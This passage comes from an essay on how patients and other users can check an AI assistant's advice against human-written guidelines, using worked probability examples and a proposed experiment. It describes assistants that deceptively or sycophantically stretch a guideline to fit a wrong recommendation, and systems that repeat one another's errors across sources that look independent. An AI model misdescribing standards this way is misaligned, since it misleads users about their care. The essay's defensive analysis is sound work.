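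The design would still miss the 60% of deceptive recommendations that fall within the guideline. If the patient's knee does lock, Dr Ames can recommend the more profitable operation without breaking any rule, and the patient would have to learn about the fee some other way. The design also wouldn't help much with questions that have no guidelines, such as who was right in a quarrel between sisters.

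### When the assistant supplies its own standard

The main difficulty is that the assistant writes both the recommendation and the range. If it wrongly recommends an immediate operation, it can also claim that the guideline accepts immediate surgery for any injury of this kind. The patient would compare the two statements, find that they match and feel reassured.

Suppose 40% of a deceptive assistant's recommendations fall outside the real guideline, as with the deceptive doctors, but the assistant describes the guideline loosely enough to cover nine in ten of those. Only 4% of its deceptive recommendations would appear to fall outside, compared with 3% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio would drop from 13 to 1.33, and a recommendation that visibly broke the stated rules would raise the patient's suspicion only to about 7%. She would be no better off than when she had only her surprise.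 She might be worse off if she took a match between the recommendation and the stated rules as proof, as people did when the two car assessments agreed.

An assistant can widen the range without planning to deceive. A model that learned something false about a treatment may well have learned something false about the guideline too. A sycophantic assistant might stretch the range to include whatever the user hopes to do. Training could reinforce this widening if graders like answers that acknowledge many options and can't check whether experts accept them all.

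An assistant could also make the range too narrow. If an assistant run by a surgical clinic left exercises off the list, Dr Bell's honest advice would look like a mistake.

The best protection is to take the range from a document that people wrote before the patient asked her question. Marchal and colleagues suggest that libraries, universities and similar bodies maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of human-vetted reference material. Medical guidelines could work the same way. The assistant would quote the relevant sentence and link directly to it, because few people in Kim and colleagues' experiment opened even one source. Software outside the model could insert the quotation so that the model could not reword it.

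The patient can take a weaker precaution on her own by asking in a new conversation which treatments the guidelines accept for her injury, without mentioning what Dr Ames recommended. The assistant then can't adjust its answer to fit the recommendation, although it may still be wrong about the guidelines.

It also helps if the assistant describes the range precisely enough to be proved wrong. For example, anyone can check the claim that section 4 accepts an immediate operation only for a locking knee. The claim that "experts take different views" is nearly impossible to refute and, like an appeal to "research" without a link, gives the patient nothing to compare with the advice.

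Even a real guideline can be out of date or differ between countries. A user who checks it would see whether the assistant misdescribed it, but not whether the guideline itself is wrong.

### Asking a second system

The patient could ask another company's assistant whether the first assistant described the guideline correctly. She learns less from the answer if the two assistants make the same mistakes.

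Suppose each assistant misdescribes the guideline in 10% of its answers and, to be cautious, that whenever both are wrong they make the same mistake. If their errors are independent, hearing the same description from both lowers the chance that it is wrong from 10% to about 1%. If the second assistant repeats 60% of the first one's errors, agreement lowers the chance only to about 6.5%. The patient can't tell these cases apart because she sees two assistants agreeing in both.

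Marchal and colleagues give reasons to expect AI systems to share some errors. Systems trained on overlapping data for similar purposes may frame problems and weigh evidence in the same way. They can also learn from one another's output, and several could publish the same claim in sources that look independent. Developers could measure the overlap in errors by asking two assistants the same questions with known answers and counting the mistakes they share, but a patient has no practical way to do this.

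When two AI systems give conflicting information, Marchal and colleagues suggest that a third could examine the records of both and decide between them. Kubsch objects that somebody must still accept or reject the third system's output. A user who accepts it without examining it still has the original problem, and adding a fourth system would not solve it.

This is a good objection to letting another model make the final judgement, but not to using one as a search tool. The patient could ask the second assistant for the sentence in the guideline that covers locking knees, then look for it in the guideline herself, where she would not find it if the assistant had made it up.

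### What checking costs

When participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment opened a source, they spent about a minute longer on the question and were more accurate, by 13 percentage points when Theta was wrong and 7 when it was right. If clicking caused all of that improvement and had the same effect with an assistant that is right 90% of the time, users would spend about 14 minutes opening sources for each additional correct answer. That much time is reasonable for avoiding a needless operation but excessive for settling a question about Brazil.

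Cognitive forcing functions are design features meant to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking them to commit to their own answer first. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?*, earlier studies found that these features reduce overreliance but don't improve appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They therefore seem to change users' criterion more than their sensitivity.

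The form of the prompt may matter little. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several designs in AI-assisted writing. After correction for multiple comparisons, the designs did not differ significantly in how often people doubted sound output, and most did not differ in how often people missed errors. The experiment may have been too small to detect modest differences.

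Forcing people to check every answer would waste much of their effort. Kubsch cites a study in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe. That is far too many to ignore, but a patient who checked every answer would spend most of her time on answers that weren't judged unsafe. Yazan and colleagues note that some people also hesitate to accept predictions from models that are much more accurate than they are.

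In one of Kubsch's examples, a physicist working with AI finished a calculation in two weeks instead of months. The physicist checked the steps that looked doubtful to an expert and accepted the rest. Checking every step would have used up the time saved. Most people lack this expertise, and someone who trusts nothing an assistant says may be left without an answer.

### Whether the safeguard belongs in the product or the user

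Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to record their evidence, and want reliable ways to trace who produced a claim. Kubsch thinks lasting protection has to come from the user's own disposition to evaluate claims. A prompt to check works only inside the product that displays it, which Kubsch compares to a walled garden. The knee patient, for example, might get used to an assistant that links to guidelines and then switch to one that doesn't.

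The two positions overlap. Marchal and colleagues also call for schools to teach people to question AI output, and Kubsch accepts that regulation could reduce how many errors users encounter. They mainly disagree about which protection to rely on when the other fails.

The evidence in this section suggests that both the display and the user's willingness to check matter. Kim and colleagues put good sources on the screen, but most participants ignored them, and a display can't protect people who won't use it. Willingness to check isn't enough either. Museum visitors compared a bad translation with the Spanish original, but this didn't help them because they couldn't read Spanish. Similarly, a patient who doesn't know the normal range of treatments needs to be told what it is.

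Kubsch's teaching proposal combines the two. The software first prompts students to evaluate an AI partner's claims and supplies some of the grounds for doing so, then gradually withdraws this help. Students make the judgements themselves throughout. An assistant for patients could similarly start by asking the patient to open section 4 and say whether her knee meets the condition, and later provide only the link. Ideally, she would learn to ask any assistant which options competent people accept and where they have written this down. Kubsch leaves open whether such habits last once the help is gone.

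### How to test the proposal

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested how people judged AI-generated answers when given an AI explanation, retrieved passages or the full source text. Wrong answers were inserted into the set in a controlled way, and the study measured accuracy, confidence, time and how often people accepted the answers.

A test of the proposal would need questions with several good answers. An expert panel would first decide which treatments were acceptable for each of, say, 20 common complaints. Participants would then see recommendations of three kinds: expected and acceptable, surprising but acceptable, and unacceptable. They would fall into four groups:

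- One would see only the recommendation.
- Another would also see an explanation as long and fluent as the range statements, but with no information about the range.
- A third would see the assistant's own description of the range, which the researchers would stretch to cover half of the unacceptable recommendations.
- The last would see the range quoted from the panel's decisions, with a link to them.

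If uncertainty about legitimate variation weakens vigilance, the last group should be more sensitive than the first two, rejecting more of the unacceptable recommendations and fewer of the surprising but acceptable ones. If range statements merely sound convincing, people in the third and fourth groups should accept more recommendations of every kind, as Kim and colleagues' participants did when they saw explanations. Comparing the stretched descriptions with the accurate ones in the third group would show how much harm an assistant can do by supplying its own standard.

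The researchers could test Kubsch's objection by inviting everyone back a month later to use a different assistant that doesn't mention the range. Participants would plan care for a fictional relative, with no mention of judging the assistant, and some of its advice would be wrong. Kubsch recommends planting errors this way because asking people to evaluate an answer prompts the checking that researchers want to observe. If people from the fourth group looked up the accepted treatments without a reminder, the display would have taught them something they could use elsewhere, rather than protecting them only while it was on the screen.
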